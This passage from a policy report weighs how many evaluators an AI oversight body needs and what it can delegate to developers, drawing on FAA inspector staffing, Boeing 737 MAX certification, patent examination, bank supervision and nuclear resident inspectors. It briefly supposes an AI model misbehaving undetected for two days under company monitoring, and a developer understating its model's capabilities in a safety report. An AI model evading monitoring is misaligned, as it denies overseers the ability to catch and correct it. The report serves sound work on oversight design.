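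The rule also has to define when the review period starts. If it starts when the developer announces that a model is ready, a developer that takes ten days to hand over its test records uses up a third of a 30-day period. If it starts only when the evaluator has everything it asked for, a slow handover would no longer shorten the review, but the two sides could then argue about whether the handover was complete.

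More money would be of limited help. According to Khan, a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present allocation. Even at $1 million a year each, the 33 evaluators in the base example would use only a third of that. Khan expects the main constraint to be the small supply of experts rather than computing power. Faster hiring rules, which OpenAI also proposes, would not close the pay gap with AI companies.

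### What happened when the FAA used the same formula

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety in the United States, has been trying for decades to calculate how many inspectors it needs. The National Research Council's *Staffing Standards for Aviation Safety Inspectors* (2007), requested by Congress, examined the FAA's methods when the agency had more than 3,600 inspectors. The FAA's main tool was a spreadsheet that divided the total hours of work needed by the hours one inspector could supply in a year, which is the formula above without the allowance for utilisation.

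Many of the spreadsheet's numbers rested on untested expert judgement. To estimate the hours that one group of inspectors spent on accidents, incidents and complaints, it multiplied the number of licensed pilots by 0.02 and then by 11. The spreadsheet's documentation, which the National Research Council reprinted, listed the source of this formula as unknown. The spreadsheet also left out some of the work, including much of the time inspectors spent managing designees, the private individuals and organisations that carry out some checks on the FAA's behalf.

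The Council's most serious objection was that the spreadsheet did not predict what would happen if the FAA had too few inspectors. A forecast that 50 missing inspectors would leave 400 inspections undone could be checked against what happened, but the spreadsheet gave only the number of additional people an office needed, so nobody could validate the model. The FAA's time records didn't help, because they showed the work inspectors had done but not the work they had skipped.

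The FAA introduced a new staffing model in October 2009. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Reliable Model for Determining the Number of Flight Standards* (2013) found that six runs in under three years had estimated national shortages ranging from 389 to 935 people. For the office that oversaw Delta Air Lines, the model estimated 44 people too many in July 2011, 63 too few six months later, and 52 too many a year after that. Much of this variation came from bad data. Inspectors had not kept up the records of which airports an airline served, and when they updated the number of captains at American Airlines, it fell by 30%. The model's figures for hours per task still came from a 2008 survey.

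The Council had estimated that a new model would cost between $900,000 and $1.2 million to build and fill with data. By 2013 the FAA had spent at least $9.9 million, and its managers didn't trust the results enough to use them. For fiscal year 2012 the agency asked Congress for 112 more positions, although its model showed a shortage of 463. The FAA also missed real shortages because the model was so often wrong. It had not looked into one office that the model showed to be 34 inspectors short, even though the managers there broadly agreed and the inspectors told the auditors that they could not do enough inspections to judge the risks at their airlines.

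Some of these faults persisted. In a later audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021) credited the FAA with improvements but found that it had taken no substantive action on three of the Council's recommendations, including one to measure how accurate the estimates were. The FAA was using the model only to produce a single national figure. The model counted the hours inspectors spent overseeing designees but not the work the designees did, so the FAA could not use it to estimate how many more inspectors it would need if it took some of that work back.

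The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* for 2026 to 2035 describes the current version. Analysts multiply the average time inspectors recorded for each activity by the number of times they expect it to be done, and experts then adjust the result. The calculation assumes that each activity will continue to take as much effort as it does now. If inspectors have been rushing because there are too few of them, the average includes their shortened times, and a workforce sized to the forecast would have to keep rushing.

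An AI oversight body could have the same problem. If its first evaluators have 30 days for a check that needs 60, their recorded hours will reflect the deadline rather than the time the check needs. To avoid this, evaluators could record what they left out of each check as well as the time they spent, and the body could list the assessments that nobody checked. This doesn't require a $10 million model. The Council thought a costly modelling effort was hard to justify even for an FAA unit with fewer than 200 inspectors, and advised that unit to improve its work records instead.

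### What less time does to a check

In the base example, halving the time for a re-performance reduces the staff from 33 to 20, but the formula doesn't measure what the body loses when checks are shorter. The best evidence on that loss comes from patents. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) studied 1.4 million applications to the US Patent Office and the roughly 9,000 examiners who decided them.

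The Patent Office gives examiners less time per application each time they move up a pay grade. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, examiners at the lowest grade in the study had 45.1 hours per application, while those at the highest had 23.4. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners should not be getting easier cases. Frakes and Wasserman compared how often the same examiners granted patents before and after their promotions.

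As an examiner's time fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. The overall grant rate was 68%. Examiners with less time also found a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less. They relied less on rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner must combine several earlier inventions to show that the new one adds little. Owners were less likely to renew the patents granted by the more senior examiners, a sign that the extra patents were of lower quality.

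Promotion changes more than the time examiners have. Supervisors may look less closely at a senior examiner's work, and at the last two promotions examiners formally gain the power to sign off on their own decisions. But grant rates jumped at each promotion, including the earlier ones, where that power did not change. They then tended to drift down as examiners spent more years in the grade, which fits examiners learning to cope with less time better than it fits examiners who have stopped trying. The study can't show directly that the extra patents were invalid. It assumes that examiners with enough time make the right decisions on average.

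The size of the effect won't carry over to AI, but the mechanism probably will. The law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse it has to grant it. A developer's assessment has much the same advantage, because the company's conclusion stands unless an evaluator finds a fault. An evaluator short of time can still confirm that the report is complete and the numbers add up, but may never get to the slower work of judging whether a better-designed test would have revealed a dangerous ability. The assessment would still appear to have passed a full check, and a body that counted only completed checks would seem to have become more productive.

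Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points if every patent examiner had the time allowed at the lowest grade in the study. In a later proposal for The Hamilton Project (2023), they recommend giving examiners more time, particularly at the higher grades. This is a reason for an AI oversight body not to assume that senior evaluators can do the same check in half the time.

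### Why a fixed ratio misleads

The base example's ratio of 5.5 evaluators per developer is not a general rule, because the workload also depends on how many assessments each developer produces and how thoroughly the evaluators check them. If the 33 evaluators only reviewed documents, the work would fill 24% of their productive hours. If they re-performed half of the assessments, it would take 133% of those hours, and the queue would keep growing. If every developer doubled its number of assessments, the body would need 65 people, even though the number of developers had not changed.

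Borrowing a ratio from another industry is no safer. The National Research Council looked at staffing methods in eight other public organisations, including the armed forces and state courts, as well as the FAA's own method for air traffic controllers. It found none that would work for aviation inspectors, because the differences between the jobs outweighed the similarities. Even for a single job, the number of staff needed depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. In May 2026, the FAA cut its target for fully qualified air traffic controllers by about 2,000, to 12,563, after reviewing its staffing models, according to AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target*.

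A ratio based on authorised positions can also overstate the number of evaluators, because some positions may be vacant. The FAA hired 338 inspectors in fiscal year 2025 and lost 424. AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* gives a 33% vacancy rate for the FAA office that oversees United Airlines, which the inspector general reported on in February 2026. At that rate, an AI oversight body would need 49 positions to have 33 evaluators at work. Yamat (2026) reports that the same audit found high turnover, and that inspectors had sometimes improperly carried out virtual inspections instead of visiting.

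An average across an organisation can hide places where almost nobody is checking. The FAA has about 4,000 inspectors nationwide, but according to an article republished by the International Federation of Airworthiness, it had two overseeing an operation at United that handles more than 2,000 engines, and one of them was due to retire within the year.

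## How aviation regulators let manufacturers approve their own work

The FAA does not have enough people to check every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it appoint a manufacturer's employees to make official safety findings on its behalf. About 80 companies take part in the FAA's main scheme of this kind, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

A manufacturer must show that its design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. Under ODA, the FAA can delegate that finding to the manufacturer's own staff. At Boeing, for example, one engineer prepares the evidence that a fuel system complies, and another decides on the government's behalf whether the evidence is good enough. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design,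 Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

The FAA has delegated work for more than fifty years, and has delegated more as aircraft have become more complex. Over the two decades to 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95%. Much else improved in that time, but the record makes it hard to argue that heavy delegation inevitably leads to accidents.

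### How a company gets and keeps the authority

A company first applies to the FAA and submits a procedures manual, which sets out the functions it will perform and how, and the limits on its authority. The U.S. Code section *Organization designation authorizations* requires the company to follow the approved manual and the FAA to inspect the delegated work regularly. Violating the manual can lead to a civil penalty.

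The company then picks the employees, known as unit members, who will make findings for the FAA. Under earlier schemes the FAA approved each of them. The policy that took full effect in 2009 let a company choose its own unit members after two years, or sooner if it had shown it could do so.

For each new design, the company writes a certification plan explaining how it will show compliance. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate. It is supposed to delegate well-understood or low-risk items and keep the safety-critical and novel ones. After the unit members make their findings, the FAA reviews some of their work, chosen according to risk, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Every aircraft built to that design also needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the FAA can delegate issuing those too.

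An FAA team supervises the company's unit, completing an 18-item checklist every year and a fuller audit every two years. The company, not the FAA, is responsible for reviewing each unit member's work. If the FAA loses confidence in the company, it can limit, suspend or terminate the authorization.

In 2015 the FAA had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers, including the ODA holders. Only Boeing had an FAA office to itself. Elsewhere, a team supervising one ODA company might also supervise others and do certification work of its own.

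### What the auditors found before the accidents

The Department of Transportation's inspector general audited ODA twice before the 737 MAX accidents. The first audit, *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011), describes a unit member who approved an aircraft's fuel system although FAA engineers said it plainly broke the rules. The engineers asked the manufacturer to remove him, but he kept approving data for the FAA throughout the dispute, which lasted nearly a year.

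The auditors also reviewed problems that the FAA had found at manufacturers between 2005 and 2008, under the schemes that ODA replaced. In 45 cases, the evidence suggested that the FAA had not read the certification plan carefully at the start. One manufacturer had no evidence that anyone had performed critical tests on a new engine component. After a plan passed its first review, a year or more could go by before FAA engineers looked at it again.

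The FAA tried to direct its engineers to the riskiest projects with a scoring tool. The tool relied on the engineers' opinions instead of accident data and tended to rate projects as low risk whatever they entered. It did not meet seven of the nine principles in the FAA's own policy on risk assessment, and the agency withdrew it in 2009 for revision.

Four years later, the auditors found that the FAA was still not basing its oversight on risk. DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) reports that roughly half of the 123 findings from recent team audits at five companies concerned minor matters such as paperwork errors. One company had used its marketing name on a technical document. Another had left informal notes in a project folder, and the issue took more than a year to resolve.

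In fiscal year 2014, 70 of the 159 FAA engineers and inspectors on the six teams the auditors reviewed did not complete the minimum number of inspections, partly because they misunderstood the requirement. One inspector responsible for nearly 400 unit members checked the work of nine; the auditors' statistician said an adequate sample would have been almost 60. The six companies had 411 unit members at suppliers, and the FAA reviewed 16 of them, none abroad.

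The FAA could not use its staffing model to work out how many people this work needed, because the model treated all ODA companies alike, whatever their size. The model also left out the Boeing office, the largest of the oversight offices with about 40 staff, so the FAA had no forecast for the office where a shortage would matter most. The manager responsible said that Boeing was large and unusual and that the agency wanted to improve the rest of the model first.

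The agency agreed to develop risk-based tools by March 2017. The inspector general's office still listed that recommendation as open in November 2025.

### What the FAA delegated on the 737 MAX

In March 2017, the FAA approved the 737 MAX, an updated version of an airliner it first certified in 1967. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both accidents, new flight-control software called MCAS, which a single faulty sensor could trigger, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

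In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept safety documents about MCAS but later handed them over, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA commissioned after the accidents. A planner relying only on the original division of work would have expected the FAA to keep two-thirds of it.

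The House committee's report is the fullest account of what followed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it is openly hostile to Boeing and the FAA, but many of its findings rest on internal documents or on the international panel's work. The Secretary of Transportation set up a separate committee, which was less critical. The experts it interviewed said that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have brought closer scrutiny or made it safer.

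The FAA's Boeing office had 45 employees in 2019, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. They oversaw about 1,500 unit members. If each engineer had 1,200 productive hours a year and spent them all on supervision, each unit member would get about 19 hours a year. The engineers also did certification work, so they had less time than that. The international panel counted two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little experience of judging whether aircraft are safe to fly.

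### Why more engineers might not have been enough

The House committee blames a shortage of FAA staff for much of the delegation, and the panel doubted that 24 engineers could both handle the items the FAA kept and supervise the rest. But the FAA also lacked information that Boeing's unit members had.

Boeing found in a simulator that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. This should have cast doubt on Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots would react, but none of the unit members who knew of it told the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to. In 2016 another unit member asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the concern, decided that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor changes, and the FAA did not hear about this concern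 either.

Boeing also influenced how new the software looked. According to an internal record from 2013, emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training, so the company would describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A unit member approved this. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS, but according to the same record, the name was for internal use.

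The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. With 48 engineers instead of 24, the FAA might have kept the MCAS documents and asked better questions about them. It still would not have received the simulator result unless someone at Boeing had sent it or an FAA engineer had known to ask for it.

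Part of the information problem came from an effort to save staff time. Under the older system, individual designees dealt directly with an FAA contact. ODA placed company managers between the unit members and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer. The international panel found that this prevented free communication about concerns. An overseer that counts only the staff hours saved by such an arrangement will overlook the concerns that no longer reach it.

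In a November 2016 Boeing survey of unit members, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers on the MAX programme knew of the survey but told the committee's staff that pressure was not a significant problem. Congress obtained the results from a whistleblower. The FAA could have suspected the problem earlier, because the 2015 auditors had found similar concerns in four companies' self-audits and noted that FAA offices did not use such audits consistently.

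In some cases, the FAA had the staff and information to act but lacked the will. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. In 2015, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases, and up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The Washington Post reported in June 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not pursued the extra money.

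A staff survey in 2019 and 2020 suggested that the problem was wider. In the FAA's certification service, 56% of respondents believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of staff across the safety organization responded, so the survey may overstate the discontent. But the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions even while the agency, under worldwide scrutiny, was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

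### What Congress and the FAA changed

Less than four weeks before the first crash, a new law required the FAA to "delegate fully" every function in a company's approved manual. The agency could limit a function only after delegating it, and only if an inspection or other investigation then showed that safety required a limit. The law came too late to affect the MAX's approval, but it shows that Congress wanted the FAA to delegate more. In December 2020, Congress removed the requirement to delegate fully, along with an instruction to ensure "full utilization" of delegated authority.

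Since January 2022, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 has required the FAA to approve each new unit member at companies that design aircraft or major components. The law also requires the agency to assign advisers who stay in touch with unit members, and it forbids company managers to interfere with the members' work. It addresses the ten-second problem directly by barring the FAA from delegating safety findings for critical systems on airliners until the agency has checked the assumptions about how people will behave.

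Congress also ordered an expert review of companies that design and build airliners. The law set aside seats on the 24-member panel for NASA, FAA staff, unions, airlines, other ODA holders and independent experts. A majority of the panel could vote to enter a company's premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. If the company called something a trade secret and the panel disagreed, a career FAA official would decide what the public could see. METR, by contrast, had to accept Anthropic's redactions.

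The panel reported in February 2024, more than three years after the law passed. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Boeing's reorganization of its ODA unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still affect unit members' pay and layoff ranking. Later that year Congress required annual ethics training for unit members.

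The month before the panel reported, a plug covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The aircraft was about two months old and had left the factory without the bolts meant to hold the plug in place. The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX aircraft a month.

This accident suggests that taking work back from a company is not enough. After the second crash, in 2019, the FAA had taken over the final certification of every new 737 MAX, so the FAA itself had issued the Alaska aircraft's airworthiness certificate. The fault arose earlier, on the production line, and the last inspection did not catch it.

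The FAA has since returned the final check to Boeing in stages. It announced that from 29 September 2025 the agency and Boeing would issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). It later decided to let Boeing certify all of them again, citing eight months of data on production quality (FAA, 2026). Funk (2026) reports that the FAA and Boeing had reached similar findings, and that FAA inspectors would now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. The monthly limit on 737 MAX production had meanwhile risen to 47.

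Having a company and its overseer inspect in alternating weeks is a clever way to test whether the company checks as strictly as the overseer, and it requires half as many inspections from the overseer as taking over completely. Similar findings from Boeing and the FAA are good evidence that Boeing was no more lenient than the FAA while it knew the FAA was comparing their results. But their results would also agree if both missed the same kind of fault.

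### When too few inspectors check an airline

Freeing inspectors from one task helps only if there are enough of them to do the others. United Airlines runs its own maintenance programme under FAA supervision, and the FAA office that oversees it had a 33% vacancy rate, according to the inspector general's February 2026 audit. Each engine inspector there had more than a thousand engines to cover. Another four inspectors covered more than 520 Boeing 737s, according to Gizmodo's *Watchdog Says FAA Lacks Resources to Properly Oversee United Airlines*. That staffing met the FAA's own rules but was not enough to carry out all the required checks.

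The office's records hid some of its staff shortage. Under FAA guidance, an inspector who cannot visit should postpone the inspection and record that resources were not available. Broderick reports in *Audit Flags Nagging FAA Maintenance Oversight Issues* that inspectors often did the work remotely instead and marked the items they could not see as "not observable". That label is meant for cases such as a de-icing check in summer. Using it made these inspections look complete, whereas postponing them would have shown managers that they needed more staff.

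Behm (2026) warned Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that the FAA's risk models do not account for the extra uncertainty of virtual inspections. The agency uses those models to decide where to inspect next, so an area inspected only virtually may appear safe and receive even less attention.

AVweb reports that some inspectors did not know they could ask for the airline's safety data. That is easier to fix than a vacancy. The FAA accepted five of the six recommendations and partly accepted the other. An earlier in-depth FAA review of United had found no significant safety problems, so the audit is evidence of weak oversight rather than of an unsafe airline.

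### What AI evaluators could leave to the company

The MAX case suggests sorting the work in an AI safety assessment by how much judgement it takes. A company can reasonably run a test if the evaluator has approved the method and pass mark beforehand and can rerun a sample. The company should not make the final decision on whether the test measures the right thing. The table applies this to typical parts of a developer-run assessment.

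| Work | Who should decide | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Running an established test with a fixed pass mark | Company | Evaluator reruns a sample |
| Repeating old tests after a minor update | Company | Evaluator has agreed that the update is minor |
| Checking that test records are complete | Company | Evaluator can open any record |
| Deciding whether a model or a risk is new | Evaluator | Company proposes an answer |
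| Approving assumptions, such as how skilled an attacker would be | Evaluator | Company supplies its evidence |
| Interpreting a borderline result | Evaluator | Company states its own view |

The decision about what counts as new is especially important because it determines how closely everything else is examined. Boeing described MCAS as an extension of an old system, and an AI company could describe a much more capable model as an update. Under the European rules, the developer already decides which changes are material enough to require a new assessment.

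The list of delegated work should also be hard to lengthen under deadline pressure. On the MAX, most of the delegation happened after the project began. An AI overseer could require a written reason for each item it delegates late, signed by someone not responsible for meeting the release date, and publish the number of such items.

The overseer should individually approve each company employee who signs findings on its behalf, and should be able to suspend any of them immediately, before any dispute is settled. This need not take many people. If six developers had 20 signatories each and vetting each person took an eight-hour day, the work would take 960 hours, which is one evaluator's yearly capacity in the base example.

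Protecting the signatories is harder, because the company still pays them. Someone outside the product team should set their pay and decide on promotions and dismissals. Signatories should be able to call the evaluators without going through a manager. The overseer could run its own anonymous survey about pressure every year, so that it doesn't have to rely on a whistleblower to learn of problems.

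Boeing's unit members broke no specific reporting rule when they kept the simulator result to themselves. An AI company's signatories should therefore also have to tell the evaluators about any result that contradicts an assumption in the assessment, even if the model passed every required test. For example, if the company assumes that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model within minutes, but in an internal trial it takes two days, the signatories should have to report that.

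The overseer must keep the power to take delegated work back, and it needs enough staff to use that power. In the base example, re-performing all 40 of one developer's assessments, instead of a quarter of them, would take another 10,800 hours a year, or about 11 more evaluators on top of 33. An overseer without this reserve could borrow people from its other work for a while, but it may need them for years. The FAA carried out the final checks on the 737 MAX alone for almost six years. A company that knew the overseer was fully booked would also have less reason to fear losing its delegated authority.

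### Where aviation is a poor guide

Aircraft designers work to hundreds of detailed regulations, so a unit member can often compare a result with a written requirement. AI evaluators have few agreed tests and even fewer agreed pass marks. Delegation failed on MCAS, which is a closer parallel to AI evaluation than most aircraft parts are, because the dispute was about how pilots would behave and the rules did not require validated methods for testing that. The share of work that an AI overseer can safely delegate is probably well below 94% for now, though it could grow as tests become standard.

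Aviation also moves more slowly than AI development. More than three years passed between the first delegation decisions on the MAX and its approval, and after that the design was largely fixed. A company that releases four AI models a year would release eight between audits held every two years. It would have released four during the year-long argument over the fuel-system engineer. An AI overseer that copied the FAA's inspection cycle would mostly audit models the company had already replaced.

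The FAA also has a power that American AI evaluators lack, because no one can sell a new airliner in the United States without its approval. It can delegate this authority to a company and take it back. AI companies test their own models because no law gives that job to anyone else. If the Commerce Department's evaluators or METR stopped trusting a company's signatories, the company could release its model anyway. Until a law or a binding contract changes that, evaluators can use these rules to decide how far to believe a company's assessment, but not to stop a release.

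## How bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee

American bank supervisors work inside the largest banks all year, and Amodei cites them as a precedent for embedded evaluators. They try to close the gap between what a company knows and what its regulator knows. Boeing's engineers, for example, knew things about the 737 MAX that the FAA did not.

A bank supervisor is a government official who checks whether a bank is run prudently and could survive heavy losses. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises the companies that own banks, as well as some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most other state-chartered banks. A very large banking group therefore usually has at least two teams of supervisors.

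### Who works inside a large bank

The OCC keeps examiners on site continuously at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets, according to its *Large and Global Financial Institutions*. These examiners work full-time on one bank, under an examiner-in-charge. A smaller bank typically has a full on-site review only once every 12 to 18 months, according to the OCC's *Examinations Overview*.

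Headcounts for a single bank rarely become public. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 70 OCC staff and 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked inside JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank. At 1,200 productive hours each, those 110 people would work 132,000 hours a year, more than four times the hours the base example allowed for all six AI developers. The OCC had roughly 690 examiners for all its large banks in 2023, judging by percentages that ICBA (2023), a trade association for community banks, took from the OCC's annual report.

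The newspaper also reported that the regulators had placed none of their 110 people in JPMorgan's chief investment office, whose traders lost more than $6 billion that year.

Federal law lets OCC examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can show them legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. It cannot redact what they read or make them leave. In return, the supervisors publish very little about individual banks and keep even their ratings confidential, as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* explains. METR, by contrast, sees less at Anthropic but publishes its conclusions.

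Supervisors disagree about whether examiners should be stationed at one bank. In 2013, the OCC invited foreign regulators to review its work, and they advised it to take resident examiners out of the biggest banks, according to American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks*. Compliance Week's *OCC pushes forward with new approach to bank supervision* reports that the OCC then planned to station fewer people on site and move its top experts to industry-wide reviews. An examiner who sees only one bank may not notice that its practices are unusual. But comparing banks also takes staff time, and in April 2026 the Fed told its supervisors of large banks to stop such comparisons unless a senior official decided that the benefits outweighed the costs.

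### How a finding becomes an order

Suppose examiners find that a bank has no tested plan for raising cash if depositors withdraw their money. They discuss the problem with the bank's managers, and their agency decides how serious it is. If it is minor, the examiners make an observation, which the bank may ignore. A more serious problem becomes a matter requiring attention (MRA), a written finding that the agency expects the bank to correct. The Fed also has a more urgent version, the matter requiring immediate attention. If the bank doesn't correct the problem, or the danger is already grave, the agency can issue a formal order and fine the bank if it violates the order.

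All three agencies set stricter conditions for these steps in 2026. The OCC and FDIC adopted a rule in August, which the OCC summarizes in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). The Fed set comparable standards through guidance instead, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) gave Fed staff the wording in the last column.

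| Step | OCC and FDIC, from 2 November 2026 | Federal Reserve, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Weakness too small for an MRA, no duty to act | Shortcoming too small for an MRA, not binding |
| MRA about safety and soundness | Imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm | Significant probability of significant financial harm |
| Order against an unsafe practice | Imprudent practice likely to cause material financial harm | "Abnormal probability of abnormal harm" |

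Harm that has already happened can also justify an MRA or an order. The OCC and FDIC can issue an MRA for a violation of banking law too, and they count a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund as harm.

The agencies argue that examiners should spend their time on risks that could make a bank fail, not on its paperwork. The FAA's experience gives this argument some support, since about half the findings in its audits of manufacturers were minor. But the new conditions had an immediate effect on existing findings, "a number of" which the Fed closed or downgraded to fit its new principles, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*.

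AI evaluators would struggle to meet a standard like this. Most of their findings will be weaknesses in procedure, such as gaps in monitoring. They could rarely show that such a weakness would probably lead to a catastrophe, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds. A bank examiner can at least calculate how much a bank would lose if interest rates rose by two percentage points. An AI oversight body that borrowed the banking process would need a lower bar for its findings, at least for the most capable models. The OCC and FDIC rule similarly requires less harm to justify an MRA at a bank whose size, complexity or activities make it riskier.

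Guynn and Williams also changed how the Fed confirms that a bank has fixed a problem. If the bank's internal auditors have checked the repair and examiners find their work satisfactory, the examiners should rely on it instead of repeating the check. They should also close the finding promptly, without waiting to see whether the repair lasts, and issue a new one if it fails. This saves a lot of hours. The rule would be risky for AI companies because they replace their models every few months, and a safeguard that worked on one model may fail on the next before anyone has a reason to look again. The Fed updated its principles again in September.

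### Why nuclear plants have a minimum number of inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also stations overseers on site, called resident inspectors, but it fixes their number by policy. Its manual, revised in June (NRC, 2026), assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. Exceptions need a senior official's approval. A resident or a qualified substitute should cover the site every working day, and a gap should not normally last more than three working days in a row. Inspectors must also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends or holidays, at times the plant can't easily predict.

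The NRC took years to reach this level. Its predecessor began a trial in 1974, and the NRC placed 20 inspectors at plants in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector.

The minimum of two resident inspectors isn't calculated from workload. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, puts routine inspections at a typical two-reactor site at 2,012 hours a year and recommends changes that would bring the total cut in inspection hours to 38%. That would leave about 1,250 hours, close to the productive year assumed earlier for one person, and inspectors from regional offices do part of that work. Even with extra time for preparation and writing up, this workload doesn't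 obviously require two residents. King nevertheless assumes that every plant will keep at least two, because they see the plant every day, respond quickly to events and can catch problems early. King even proposes giving them some of the regional inspectors' work to keep them fully occupied.

The commissioners approved the cut in March 2026. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) cites better industry performance, new technology, and directions from Congress and the president to reduce the burden on plants. King's evidence on performance is fairly strong. Since 2020, sudden reactor shutdowns have been about half as common as in the early 2000s. Events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60% in 25 years.

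King rightly gives less weight to a fall in the number of minor findings. The number was lowest in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. An AI oversight body that cut its staff because evaluators were finding few faults could easily be making a mistake, since they might be finding few because they were checking too little. It would not have 25 years of accident data to correct that mistake.

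### Banks that measure their own risk

Bank supervisors leave a central part of measuring risk to the banks. A bank has to fund some of its lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors are affected. The Basel rules, a set of international standards, determine how much. Under the simpler method, each type of loan has a fixed risk weight. Since Basel II, the version agreed in 2004, large banks have been able to use their own models instead if their supervisor approves them. The bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula in the rules converts this estimate into a capital requirement.

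A small change in a bank's own estimate of default risk can make a large difference to the capital it needs. Basel II's standard assumptions are that a loan to a large company runs for two and a half years and that the bank would lose 45% of it in a default. On those assumptions, a bank needs about $7.4 million of capital for a $100 million loan if it estimates a 1% probability of default. If it estimates 0.5%, it needs about $5.6 million, a quarter less.

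Banks are supposed to catch their own bad models. One group builds a model, and a separate group validates it by examining the reasoning and data behind it, monitoring its performance in use, and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. US guidance from 2011 set out this routine, and examiners generally checked how well the bank had followed it instead of rebuilding the model themselves. In the terms used for AI evaluators, examiners mostly reviewed documents and left re-performance to the bank.

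The three agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and matching documents from the OCC and FDIC. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC says the guidance sets no enforceable standards and a bank will not face criticism for failing to comply, according to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors can still criticize a bank if its poor management of models is linked to an unsafe practice or a violation of law. The guidance does not apply to generative or agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), so a planner can't use it as a ready-made standard for validating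 tests of frontier models.

Germany's experience shows how self-measurement can go wrong. In *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied individual loans from the period when German banks switched from fixed weights to their own models. The banks switched one portfolio at a time, so the researchers could compare loans under the two methods within the same bank and the same economy.

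In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues found that the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, which is at least as large as the error in the example above. Loans under the models defaulted more often than loans under the fixed weights, although they required less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the people setting the rates knew about the extra risk. Underreporting was worse at banks that had more to gain from it.

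The German supervisors had approved these models. They might have found the problem with more staff, but comparing the risk a bank reported with the interest it charged would have pointed to it with fairly little work. AI evaluators could make the same kind of comparison. If a developer states in its safety report that an AI model cannot carry out a month of research unaided, but assigns the model month-long research projects in its internal plans, one evaluator with access to both documents could see the contradiction in an afternoon.

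### What happened when the supervisors left

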